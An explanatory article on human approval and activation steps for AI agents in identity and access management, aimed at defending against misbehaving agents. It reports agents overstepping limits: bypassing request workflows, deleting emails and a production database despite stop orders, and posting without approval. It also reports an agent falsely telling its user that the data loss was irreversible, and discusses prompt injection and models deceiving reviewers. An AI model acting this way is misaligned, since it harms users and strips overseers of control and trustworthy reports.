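# Human approval and activation steps for AI agents that carry out operational actions

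## How an AI system that advises differs from one that acts

An AI system that helps run an organisation's computers can either advise or act. An *advisory system* produces recommendations or drafts but cannot carry them out, so a person decides whether to act on them. An *executing agent* has tools and credentials that let it change other systems itself, for example by creating an account, widening a permission or rewriting a security policy. Under human approval, a person must approve the agent's proposed action before it takes effect. This matters a great deal in identity and access management (IAM), the systems that establish who or what is acting and control what they may do, because a change there also determines who can make later changes.

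### One request, handled twice

*A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a Biometric Update article by product leader Vivek Vuppala, follows a hypothetical employee named Emily. She has a customer review the next day and asks her company's AI assistant for view access to the usage dashboard of a client called Acme.

Suppose Emily needs access to a dashboard and the assistant can only advise. It can find the dashboard's name, tell her who owns it and draft a request for her to send. The owner or an administrator then signs in to the analytics application with their own account and adds Emily to the list of viewers. If the assistant picked the wrong dashboard (two may have nearly the same name), Emily and the owner can catch the mistake before anyone acts on the request. The application's log correctly names whoever added her as the person who made the change.

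Now suppose the system is an executing agent. The fast way to build one, Vuppala writes, is to let it borrow a powerful identity such as a shared admin account. Emily types the same sentence, and the agent calls the application's permission endpoint, the address that accepts changes to who may see what. She has access moments later. If the agent picks the wrong dashboard, it exposes another client's data, because there is no draft stage in which someone could catch the mistake. Because the agent held the credential and made the change, the log shows only a service account. If someone asks months later why Emily can see those figures, there is no record of who wanted the access or who, if anyone, approved it.

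Vuppala's team saw something close to this in testing. A tester mentioned to an assistant that the dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was tomorrow. Within seconds, the agent skipped the access request it was built to file and tried the permission endpoint directly, though nobody had told it to. With the endpoint within reach, a remark about a deadline was enough to trigger this without an attacker. This is one practitioner's anecdote about one test, and he doesn't say how often it happened.

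Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* describes a proof of concept by Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone in which an agent reads contracts and turns them into network access policies. A Vodafone manager says the agent finishes within a day what would typically take an engineer several weeks of coordination. Those weeks are mostly waste, but several people look at the policy during them, so an organisation that eliminates the delay also loses a check it may never have written down.

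Telling a running agent to stop is a poor substitute for requiring approval before it acts. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, Summer Yue, who heads safety in Meta's AI division, wrote on X that an agent built on the OpenClaw software deleted emails against clear instructions and kept going despite her commands to stop.

### The vocabulary of access

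*Authentication* establishes who or what is calling, as when Emily signs in. *Authorisation* is the separate decision about what that caller may do. People often confuse the two, and the confusion does more harm when an agent is involved. Emily's sign-in shows who is asking and her request shows what she wants, but neither determines what the agent may do on her behalf.

A *role* is a named set of permissions, such as "viewer" or "administrator". A person or program given a role gets every permission in it, including any the task does not need. A *service account* belongs to a program rather than a person. For example, a nightly backup job might run under one. Several programs, and sometimes several people, may share a service account, so its name in a log may not show which of them acted.

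An *access token* is a piece of data that a program presents with each call in place of a password. In well-made systems, the token also specifies what its holder may do and for how long. OAuth is the common standard for issuing them, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering it for a project on agents. The draft paper for that project, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), notes that the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools, already uses OAuth as its main method of authorising agents.

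Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, points out that static API keys (fixed strings that give a program access to a service) likewise don't prove identity and tend to give access to the whole service. Developers often leave both unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent that finds one can use it, and the receiving system cannot tell that the agent was never meant to have it.

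*Least privilege* is the rule against giving anyone more access than a specific task needs. Organisations approximate it for employees by assigning permissions to roles. This is harder with agents, because an agent given a broad instruction may try several routes to the goal, and nobody can list in advance every permission those routes will require. Booth and colleagues put this problem to industry as an open question. For the dashboard, Vuppala gives the agent authority only to submit a single request for Emily's account to view one dashboard. That authority lapses if the agent does not use it, and Emily must confirm again before the agent can request a different dashboard.

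A log shows more clearly who acted when the agent has its own identity. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion piece, explains that when an agent uses an employee's credentials, the log may show that the account entered a system but not whether the employee did it, an agent did it for them, or the agent got there by an unexpected route. NIST wants agents to carry their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates them. An extension called OAuth Token Exchange supports this by letting an agent act on an employee's behalf under its own identity, so that both identities are recorded. This matters for non-repudiation, which means that people cannot credibly deny actions they authorised and that nobody can pin on them actions they did not authorise.

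### Where the line falls

The same language model can advise or act, depending on what it can access. Booth and colleagues treat security agents that "either take or recommend" actions as a single use case, which makes sense for a project about identity because both kinds read sensitive data. But the two differ a good deal in where human approval belongs, because when an agent only recommends disabling an account, the account keeps working until a person disables it.

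An advisory AI system can gain the ability to act without anyone deciding that it should. NIST describes developers who run agents on their own machines under their own user accounts, so that the agent inherits every entitlement the developer has. It also describes *elicitation*, in which an agent asks its user for more input during a task. An agent can use elicitation to ask which of two dashboards the user meant, but it can also use it to ask for a password. Once the user types the password in, an assistant that everyone regarded as advisory can sign in as that user. An organisation that wants to know which of its AI systems can carry out actions should therefore check the credentials and connections each one has today, which are stronger evidence than the purpose it was bought for.

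The same system can act in one area and only advise in another. For example, an assistant may have full freedom to post on the staff forum but no access to the customer database.

### Review, approval and activation

*Review* is a person's examination of a proposed action, with or without the power to stop it. An *approval step* is a point at which the action cannot proceed until an authorised person accepts it. In practice, either can happen without the other. For example, an analyst may read the agent's log every morning without approving any actions, and a manager may click "approve" on forty requests without opening them.

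*Activation* is the separate step that makes an approved change take effect. It needs its own name because time passes between the decision and the effect, and the facts may change in the meantime. In Vuppala's design, after the designated approver signs, a provisioning service, whose credential the agent never sees, takes the approved details from the workflow record. It then checks again that Emily qualifies for access to the dashboard and that the approver is still entitled to grant it. If Emily no longer works for Acme, the workflow pauses so that somebody can review the request. The service requests access from the application only after these checks pass. A missing licence can still lock Emily out, so the agent checks what she can see from her account before telling her that the link works.

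Emily's viewing right is a *privilege*, and activating it affects one account. An organisation can also activate a *policy*, a rule that governs many accounts, such as requiring all finance staff to sign in with a hardware key. An error in a policy affects everyone it covers, possibly including the administrators who would have to fix it. In the Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone project, policies written by the agent go through separate stages. Each policy has a dry run, a person must explicitly validate high-risk identity changes, and a controlled rollout then brings the policy into force. The engineers also deliberately feed the system conflicting or incomplete data to test the model's judgement across cases rather than any one policy.

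Finally, someone activates the agent itself by registering its identity, issuing its credentials and switching it on. This decision is easy to underrate. The person who activates an agent accepts actions that nobody has proposed yet and can judge only the limits on them, whereas someone approving a privilege or a policy can read the specific change. Approval of a pilot project does not cover what the agent does in its third week unless someone has said that it does.

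### Why an agent takes a harmful action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of the company's coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous, and they apply to access management with little change. Anthropic's defence against all four is to block the action. A large part of the appeal of an approval step is that the defence is the same whatever the cause, so the reviewer can judge the proposed action without diagnosing the agent. But a reviewer is more likely to judge correctly with some causes than with others.

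*Overeager initiative* means that the agent understands the goal and works towards it, but goes further than the user would accept. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub authentication token to an internal computing cluster. In another, an agent met an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens that might work. Vuppala's test agent is another example. Human approval suits this problem well, because the person who set the task knows how far they meant it to go, and the excess is often visible in the action, as when an agent told to ask for access issues a command to grant it. However, Anthropic observes that such actions look like reasonable problem-solving, so a hurried reviewer may approve them. An agent that skips the request form also skips the person who would review it,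 so the receiving system, not the agent's instructions, has to enforce the approval.

An agent makes an *honest mistake* when it misjudges what an action will affect. It may mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or a colleague's branch of the code for its own. One user told an agent "cancel my job", and the agent listed the jobs on the cluster and tried to delete the closest match by name, though that job could have been someone else's. A reviewer can stop this kind of error if they know something the agent does not. For example, if an agent proposes to delete "an unused test group" that the night shift actually uses to get into the pharmacy system, a reviewer who sees only that description will approve the deletion because the description repeats the agent's mistake.

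The third cause is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file, a web page or the output of a tool, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. A person is more likely to catch the resulting action if it looks unusual. Sending stored passwords to an unknown address looks wrong in any context, but adding one contractor to a group looks routine. The agent's explanation is little help because the planted text may have influenced it too.

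The last possibility is *a model pursuing a goal of its own*, usually called misalignment. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it tests every model for it before release. Osmonbekov later reported in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that, by August 2026, three large developers had acknowledged agents that broke out of the limits set for them. An overeager agent could do the same, so these admissions do not establish that any of the models had an aim separate from its task. A human step could still stop a conspicuous act by a misaligned model, even if nobody knew the motive. It would be much weaker against a model that chose its actions for how they would look to the reviewer, or that split one harmful change among a dozen requests, each acceptable alone.

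So a human step should work well against overreach, fairly well against mistakes and injected instructions where the request shows the true target, and poorly against deliberate concealment. This assumes an attentive reviewer, and real reviewers miss some of what they are shown.

### Misuse, and the confused deputy

Anthropic's list leaves out the person giving the instructions. That is defensible for a coding tool, where the user's wishes define what the agent may do and the danger is that the agent departs from them. In access management, the user often isn't the authority. Emily may confirm twice that she wants the dashboard and still have no right to it. An employee who plans to take a client list to a competitor will also confirm the request. Asking the requester to approve therefore protects against an agent that misunderstood the requester, but not against a requester who means harm.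 Protecting against a harmful requester requires approval from a second person with authority over the resource.

An agent is easier to misuse when it has more power than its user. Security engineers call this the *confused deputy problem*, in which someone steers a trusted component into using its privileges for the wrong party. Emily cannot add herself to the dashboard, but the agent can because it is using a borrowed admin account. When she mentions the absent owner and the deadline, the agent sends the command, and the application accepts it because the account has administrator rights. No one has stolen a password and every check works as designed, but the application does not check on whose behalf the administrator is acting. Hidden instructions in a document can steer the agent in the same way, possibly to benefit someone unknown to the company.

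No single control solves this problem. In October 2026 NIST published ten design principles for agent identity, and Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that stopping a confused deputy requires combining four things: delegation, least privilege, policy separation and deterministic access decisions. For the dashboard, delegation means the agent has Emily's limited authority, not an administrator's, and least privilege means it cannot grant access at all. Policy separation keeps the component that chooses what to attempt apart from the one that decides what to permit. Deterministic access decisions come out the same however persuasive the conversation was. A human approver adds judgement, provided the request names Emily. If it names only the agent, the approver is as poorly placed to judge it as the application was.

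### When a person carries out the advice

A person can also act as a deputy for an AI system. An administrator who follows the system's recommendation lends it every permission they hold, even if the system has none. Taking away an agent's credentials therefore prevents it from making changes itself, but it can still influence the people who can make them.

The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* described a March 2026 incident at Meta, drawing on internal communications and an incident report. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the incident took place. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer used an in-house agent tool to analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The advice was wrong, according to NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*.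 The employee followed it, which exposed sensitive company and user data to unauthorised staff for about two hours. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. The spokesperson said that no user data was mishandled, and The Decoder adds that the company had no evidence of anyone exploiting the access.

The agent took one action without permission, which was to publish a forum post. It only gave advice about the systems that held the data, and an employee made the change that exposed them. The headlines about a rogue agent were therefore only partly accurate. The Decoder notes that the post was labeled as AI-generated, so the employee had some warning about its source.

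It is hard to tell from outside how much the advice was to blame. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* mentions that, according to Meta's internal report, other unspecified issues contributed to the breach. A well-guarded system might also have refused the employee's change or limited what it exposed. A human could have checked the advice at two points. If the tool had waited for approval, the engineer could have read the answer before the tool posted it. The employee, like any user of an advisory system, stood between the advice and its effect, and so was the reviewer, the approver and the person who activated the change.

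## Deciding which actions need a person

The employee at Meta who followed an agent's bad advice could have questioned it before changing anything. An agent that carries out actions itself pauses only where someone has built in a pause, so an organisation has to decide beforehand which actions must wait for a person.

Most of the 15 systems compared in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ask the user to approve each command or call. That may suit a programmer watching one agent, but an IAM team whose agent handles several hundred tickets a day would spend most of its time clicking "approve".

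The agent should not decide which of its own actions need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, recommends that system designers or operators decide this. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an experimental interface for supervising agents in which a model judges whether a person must approve each proposed action, with an instruction to require approval when unsure. This makes sense on the open web, where nobody can list every button an agent might press. An IAM system has a finite list of operations, so people can sort them in advance. This also avoids relying on a model that reads the same conversation as the agent and may be misled by the same planted text. A model could still add approvals that the fixed list does not require, as long as it cannot remove any.

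### Five properties of an action

Deciding which actions need a person starts with a list of every operation the agent's credentials permit, including those nobody expects it to use. The list should include each operation's arguments as well as its name, because the risk can depend on them. For example, resetting an intern's password and resetting the chief administrator's may use the same tool call, but the second could give someone control of the whole system.

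A single instruction may also contain several actions. The Directorate describes an agent with broad write access that installs software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and, "while you are at it", clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs. Classifying the request as "patching" would miss the deletion.

The first criterion is *reversibility*, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for automating security work, treats as the most important because an organisation can recover from an error it can undo, though with some loss. But an undo command is weak evidence that an action is reversible. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for exact restoration: somebody has recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible for the action can restore that state without help, and no outsider has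 seen or acted on the changed state. Removing Emily from the dashboard's viewers restores the original list, but she still knows the figures she read.

Restoring the earlier state can also cause damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, restoring a saved copy erased a colleague's later edits in every case where there were any. Similarly, an administrator who restores last night's group memberships could erase legitimate changes made this morning.

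*The number of people or systems affected* distinguishes a change to one account from a policy that covers the whole workforce. *Privilege gained* is what someone can do after the action that they could not do before, including what they can grant to others. *Data exposed* depends on what data people can now read and who can read it, even if nobody has read it yet. *Effect outside the organisation* covers invitations to contractors, messages to customers and anything else the organisation cannot take back.

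The worst of the five answers decides whether an action needs a person, because averaging them would make a small, quick change to one account look safe even if it creates an administrator.

### Five outcomes

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sets out a simpler scheme. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions on its own. Medium-risk actions go ahead and the operator is notified, while high-risk or irreversible actions need explicit approval. A gateway between the agent and its tools applies the tiers, and an automated filter rejects output that breaks policy so that reviewers don't spend time on it. If nobody answers an approval request in time, it goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. The organisation logs who made each decision, when and why.

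Three tiers are enough for many business processes, but access management needs two more, because some changes are too dangerous to rest on one person's judgement and others have no place in an agent's work at all. The five outcomes are:

- **Run freely.** The agent acts and the system keeps its normal log.
- **Run and notify.** The agent acts, and a named person promptly learns what changed and how to reverse it.
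- **Wait for approval.** Nothing happens until one authorised person accepts the action. If nobody answers, the request lapses.
- **Require two approvers.** Two different authorised people must accept, and the requester is neither of them. Sample code in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* enforces part of this by rejecting a second approval from the same user.
- **Never permit.** The agent has no means of performing the action, whoever approves. A person may still do it from their own account.

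An organisation can then put each action through these steps, stopping at the first that applies:

1. If the action would weaken the limits on the agent or the record of what it does, never permit it.
2. If one mistaken approval could give somebody control of many accounts, or disrupt a large part of the organisation, require two approvers.
3. If the action gives anyone new access, exposes sensitive data, has an effect outside the organisation or is hard to undo, make it wait for approval.
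4. If it changes something that staff can quickly restore, and affects few people, let it run and notify someone.
5. If it changes nothing and sends information nowhere new, let it run freely.

Any action that nobody has classified waits for approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a system that gives the same protection but checks in a different order. It checks its prohibitions first, then its automatic permissions, and sends all other actions to a person.

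### Eleven access-management actions

The table applies these steps to an agent working for an IAM team in an ordinary company. A bank or a hospital might reasonably be stricter in several rows.

| Action | What decides it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read a sign-in log | Changes nothing; the agent already has permission to read it | Run freely |
| Draft an access policy | Has no effect until someone activates it | Run freely |
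| Reset an ordinary user's password after verifying the user | One account, no new privilege, quick to correct | Run and notify |
| Suspend a suspicious session for one hour | Urgent, and ends by itself | Run and notify |
| Add a member to a group | Gives someone new access | Wait for approval |
| Share a folder with an outside contractor | Exposes data outside the organisation | Wait for approval |
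| Create credentials for another agent | Creates a new actor with powers of its own | Wait for approval |
| Activate a sign-in policy for all staff | Could lock out the whole workforce | Require two approvers |
| Grant an administrator role | The recipient can change many other accounts | Require two approvers |
| Disable logging | Removes the evidence of later actions | Never permit |
| Change the agent's own permissions | Removes the limits on every later action | Never permit |

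Reading a sign-in log is safe as long as its contents aren't shared. Sending the log to someone is a separate action that needs approval, because the log may show where employees were and when. An agent can draft a policy without approval, even if the draft is bad, because activating the policy is a separate step with its own approvers.

The placement of password resets is the most debatable. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to credentials in a class that needs approval every time. But the company Dayos automates password resets, according to a case study in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Dayos scored each kind of IT ticket on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles password resets, access requests and status inquiries, about 60% of tickets,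 without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30%, such as repairs to failed connections between systems, need an engineer's sign-off. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which include security changes and permission modifications.

Dayos's handling of resets is sensible if the identity check is good, but its handling of access requests is harder to defend. The person who requests access is the one who confirms the agent's proposal, so Emily's confirmation didn't establish that she was entitled to the dashboard. Dayos also counts these tickets as fully reversible, which is doubtful for any request that lets someone read confidential data. The case study doesn't say what kinds of access it covers, and it gives no error rate.

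The agent suspends sessions without approval because an attacker may finish before a reviewer opens the request. For such cases, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that an accountable person set limits in advance on what the agent may do without waiting for approval, and that staff be able to veto actions as they happen and audit a sample afterwards. If an action falls outside those limits and cannot wait for approval, the agent may not take it. The limits on suspending sessions might be ordinary accounts only, one hour each, and no more than ten at a time. Without the limit of ten, an attacker who could make sessions look suspicious could use the agent to lock everyone out.

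Adding someone to a group can give them a lot of access that isn't obvious, because groups often open folders and applications that you couldn't guess from the group's name. The group's owner is the natural approver. Issuing new credentials to another agent needs more care than issuing them to a program that does one fixed job, because the agent may act in ways its creator never proposed. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) puts this kind of delegation last of its twelve classes of action and labels it "amplifying". The Directorate wants any such grant to have an expiry time and a recorded chain of who gave what to whom.

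The ban on disabling logging is stricter than the Directorate's published advice, which would hold a request to delete logs until a person has reviewed and approved it. This implies that an agent may sometimes delete logs. But an agent rarely needs to switch off logging to do IAM work, and a mistaken approval would hide the evidence of the mistake. An engineer who has to stop a faulty logging service can do it from their own account.

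### Why an agent must not approve its own request

An approval is useful when the approver might know or notice something the agent did not. If the agent misread a group's name, it will misread it again when it checks its own request. If it was manipulated by planted text into adding a contractor, that text will still be there when it reviews the request. A model may well catch some of its own mistakes on a second look, but this is a quality check and doesn't independently authorize the action.

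Changes to the agent's own permissions are a special case because a single one can let the agent bypass every later approval. An agent that could add "may grant administrator roles without review" to its own settings would need to get only one bad request through. Such changes are therefore listed as prohibited in the table. The Directorate also wants agents barred from modifying their own privileges.

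An agent can reach the same result indirectly by adding itself to a privileged group, creating a second agent with wider powers or editing the file that holds its approval settings. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform that guards against the last of these. Its agents may freely edit files in the user's project folders, but any write elsewhere in the home directory needs the user's consent, because such a write could change the agent's own permission configuration. An IAM team should look for similar routes, such as a group whose members can edit the approval rules.

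### When an approval step pays for itself

The sorting shows where approval seems appropriate. A simple calculation shows whether it is worth its cost.

Let *p* be the probability that a proposed action is harmful and *L* the loss if it goes ahead. Let *c* be the *catch rate*, the share of harmful proposed actions that a reviewer refuses. Without review, the expected loss per action is *p* × *L*. With review, the harmful actions that the reviewer misses still go ahead, so the expected loss falls to *p* × *L* × (1 − *c*). The difference is what the review saves, and approval pays when this exceeds its total cost, *R*:

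*p* × *L* × *c* > *R*

*R* is the sum of the costs of the reviewer's time, the delay, and refusing harmless actions by mistake. Suppose the reviewer's time costs $1 and the delay costs $1.50. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests and each refusal costs $50 to sort out, that adds about $0.50, for a total of $3.

Now take an action with a 0.5% chance of harm and a $20,000 loss. The expected loss without review is $100. These figures are illustrative, as are the two catch rates:

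| | 60% catch rate | 13.6% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss avoided per action | $60.00 | $13.60 |
| Net benefit after $3 of review cost | $57.00 | $10.60 |
| Expected loss that remains | $40.00 | $86.40 |
| Loss at which review breaks even | $1,000 | about $4,400 |

The break-even loss is *R* divided by *p* × *c*, so a weaker reviewer is worth paying for only when the potential loss is larger. With $20,000 at risk, even a reviewer who caught 3% of harmful actions would cover the $3 review cost. If a harmful action costs only $200 to fix, the better reviewer saves an average of $0.60 per review, so the approval step loses money.

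A positive result shows that review is better than no review, but another option may be better still. If staff could reverse a bad change quickly enough to cut the loss from $20,000 to $500, review at a 60% catch rate would save only $1.50, less than it costs, so notification would be the better choice. For password resets, the main danger is an impostor who has already passed the identity check. A reviewer who sees only "identity verified" will catch few impostors, so the money would be better spent on a stronger identity check.

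A second approver is worth the cost only if they catch enough of the harm that the first one misses. If the first approver catches 60% of an expected $100 loss, $40 remains. A second who caught 60% of that would save another $24 for perhaps another $3. But two people who read the same misleading description tend to miss the same things, so the second would probably catch less than 60%. To break even, they must catch at least 7.5% of what the first missed.

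The remaining loss also affects whether the agent should perform the action at all. With the better reviewer, each action still costs an average of $43 in review and in harm the reviewer misses. If using the agent saves only $20 of an administrator's time, the administrator should keep doing the task, unless they would make costly mistakes of their own.

Approval steps can also weaken one another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that approving every action at high volume catches less than auditing a sample of well-bounded ones, because reviewers grow complacent. It doesn't measure the difference. But if many trivial requests lowered a reviewer's catch rate from 60% to 13.6%, each $20,000 action in the queue would lose $46.40 of protection. A team that adds an approval step should consider how it will affect the review of requests already in the queue.

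### Where the method is weak

The 0.5% figure for *p* is an assumption, and a new agent has no history from which to estimate it. Calculating the break-even probability and asking whether the true figure could plausibly be higher is often easier. With a $20,000 loss and a $3 review, break-even is one harmful action in 4,000 if reviewers catch 60% of harmful actions, and about one in 900 if they catch 13.6%. Even after 1,000 independent actions without harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit, and review would pay for itself at that rate with either catch rate. Bringing the limit down to one in 4,000 would take about 12,000 clean actions. This also assumes that conditions stay the same, but an attacker who learns which actions go unreviewed will choose those.

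How to sort actions is also uncertain. Sufi, with AI assistance, rated 148 tools for reversibility. His ratings matched the draft labels in his and Waghmare's registry for only 75 tools and were stricter for 67. Waghmare and Sufi do not treat either set as correct. Much of the disagreement came from assumptions about who might observe a change and who could reverse it, so an organisation should record its reasons for each placement along with the outcome.

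**Rare catastrophic losses.** Suppose one action in ten million would cause a $50 million loss. The expected loss is $5 per action, so a review that catches 60% of these errors saves $3, barely covering its cost. A company that would not survive losing $50 million should not rely on that average, particularly if its agents perform a million such actions a year, when the annual chance of the loss is almost 10%. If the worst plausible result exceeds what the organisation could absorb, the action needs two approvers or a ban, however low the expected loss. Narrower permissions help more than either if they make the worst result impossible.

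Routine actions that are harmless on their own can cause harm in combination. For example, an agent that has read a client list can leak it by putting the names into the address of a web page it fetches. Waghmare and Sufi handle this with a rule based on what the agent has already done in the session. Once an agent has read data, any action that could send information out moves to the strictest class unless its destination is on an approved list.

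A test of the session rule replayed recorded agent runs, some of which contained injected attacks. In 29 runs, a successful attack could be linked to a particular action. A simple rule based on reading and writing would have paused 18 of those actions, and the session rule would have paused all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the session rule added only nine approval requests to the 1,895 that the simpler rule already produced. All 11 additional catches came from treating web fetches as possible leaks. The runs came from a single older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the replay cannot show whether a person would have refused the actions.

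Other sequences build up slowly. Twenty separately approved actions might each add the same contractor to one more group, until the contractor can both create a supplier and pay it. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a framework for military agents, proposes an "irreversibility budget" to limit this. Each action gets a score from 0 for fully reversible to 1 for irreversible, and the agent must stop for fresh human authorisation when the running total reaches a limit. In IAM, each group addition might score 0.1 with a limit of 1, so the agent would pause after the tenth. The scores are somewhat arbitrary. Two agents with separate budgets could also do twice as much as one, so it makes sense to keep a total for each person receiving access as well as for each agent.

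Both rules depend on someone having foreseen the kind of sequence of actions involved. Huang and Zhou therefore recommend nested limits that cap the damage whatever the agent is doing, such as network restrictions, spending caps and limits on how often it may call a service. For example, allowing an agent to change no more than 50 accounts an hour limits the damage even from a sequence nobody foresaw.

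## Enforcing the approval outside the model

The easiest way to enforce human approval is to list the actions that require it in the agent's instructions, but this is also the weakest. The model processes an instruction such as "confirm before acting" as text alongside the task, the documents and the tool results. It may follow the instruction a hundred times and then fail to follow it. If the agent holds a working credential when this happens, the receiving system carries out the command because it cannot detect that approval was required.

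### Two agents that had orders to wait

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the safety director at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. It deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026). Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots she posted of her instant messages ordering the agent to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini. International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* recounts that the agent later apologised and promised that it would not happen again. Like the original instruction, that promise was only text and did not bind the agent.

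Yue had tried the agent for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, where it performed well. A trial like that measures how often an agent obeys under its own conditions, but doesn't test whether anything would stop the agent if it disobeyed. On longer jobs, an instruction can also be lost, because the software that runs an agent often condenses earlier messages to make room for new ones, and the summary can leave the instruction out.

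*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the episode to show that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. To suggest deletions, an agent only has to read mail and write a list, so Yue's agent could have done this with a read-only token. The mail server would then have refused every deletion, even if the agent had still ignored her.

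In the other well-known case, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing the agent and wrote on X on 18 July 2025 that it had deleted "our entire database" during a code freeze, when nobody may change the live system. SFist (2025) reproduces the post and mentions that the agent also disregarded an order to show all proposed changes before making them. Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts that the deletion removed data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

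In a technical freeze, the system rejects changes from everyone. Lemkin's database accepted the agent's command, so what people called a freeze did not restrict the agent's credential. The agent then told him that nobody could undo the deletion, and he seems to have believed it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covers database changes, and the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry lists the agent's claim as incorrect. An operator should therefore check whether the platform can restore the data before trusting the agent's account of the damage. The agent's statement that it had "panicked", generated after the event, is likewise poor evidence of the cause.

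Both accounts rest mainly on the users' own posts, and no independent investigation has established why the model acted. The case for enforcing approval outside the model doesn't depend on the reason, because in both accounts a person had told the agent to wait, but the agent had a working credential and the command went through.

### Where the refusal can happen

An organisation can block an unapproved action in the software that runs the agent, in a gateway between the agent and its tools, or in the application that receives the command.

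*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a check in the agent's own software. The agent writes code to carry out its task, and the system scans that code for calls to sensitive tools before running it. If it finds one, execution stops until somebody approves, unless the operator has configured automatic approval. This is better than asking the agent what it plans to do, because the scan examines the calls the agent is about to make. But it only catches calls it recognises, and it gives no protection if the agent can alter the scanning software.

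Yan built a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and a tool server and forwards, holds or blocks each call. A language model labels each tool from its name and description. If its answer is invalid or uncertain, or if no rule covers the tool, the proxy refers the call to a person. On 100 tools the model had not seen, its labels exactly matched the human ones for 69%, and it got the main action right for 90%. Yan deliberately chose hard cases, so ordinary tools should produce fewer errors. But if the model labels a tool wrongly with confidence, the proxy applies the wrong rule. An IAM team avoids this risk by sorting its operations by hand. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* likewise has fixed rules override a model's output.

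Rules can also conflict. The scanning system applies the matching policy with the highest priority, while Yan's proxy applies the most restrictive one. Applying the most restrictive policy is the safer default for access changes, because a mistake in the priority order could allow an action that another rule bans.

A gateway only controls the traffic that passes through it. An agent that finds an API key in a configuration file may be able to call the application directly, so the application has to refuse such calls as well. In Vuppala's Biometric Update article, the agent connects through a narrow endpoint that can check access but not change it. If the agent tries to grant Emily access itself, as his test agent did, the application rejects the call because it came from the agent, regardless of what prompted it. The agent and administrators need separate accounts so that the application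 can tell them apart.

### One request from proposal to result

Emily's request for the Acme dashboard shows how the parts fit together.

The agent submits its proposal as a set of fields instead of a sentence. The fields contain system identifiers, which stay correct if somebody renames the dashboard. Emily's identity comes from her signed-in session, and the agent finds the dashboard in a catalogue that lists only what she may discover. The agent shows Emily exactly what it will submit. When she confirms, the workflow records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the single request that the agent may submit.

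**Policy check.** The workflow compares the submission with that record and verifies which agent sent it. It then applies fixed rules to confirm that Emily works on the Acme account and is allowed to request viewing access. Under those rules, the workflow sends the action to a person because it gives somebody new access.

**Hold.** The workflow saves the request and gives the agent a tracking number. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that stores the whole call, including the tool's name, its parameters and the accounts or objects they refer to. After approval, the system runs the stored call, so the parameters can't change while the request waits. The agent can work on other tasks in the meantime. If the approver refuses, the agent receives the reason and can pass it on. Letting the agent continue can also prevent timeouts. On one of AWS's platforms, an agent that blocks while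 it waits for a reviewer stops answering health checks, and the platform ends its session after 15 minutes.

The workflow looks up the dashboard's owner and notifies that person. It should not take the approver's name from the agent, which might supply the wrong one. The approver authenticates, reads the request and accepts or refuses it. In the pattern AWS describes, the paused workflow issues a *task token*, a string that identifies the pause. An approval application collects the approver's decision and returns the token with a message to continue or stop. The application holds the credentials for sending that message, so the approver never handles them. The agent should not be able to read the credentials or the token.

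**Execution.** The provisioning service checks Emily's eligibility and the approver's authority, as described earlier, then submits the stored access request to the application. The agent plays no part in this step. A message from the agent that the owner approved the request has no effect, because the service reads the decision from the workflow.

A separate service logs the outcome. It records the agent's failed attempt to grant access in the same log, linked to the original request, and the agent cannot edit either entry. AWS would also record when the reviewer received the request and when they answered, so that approvals that took two seconds can be spotted.

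The credentials sit as follows:

| Stage | Who acts | What they hold | What it can change |
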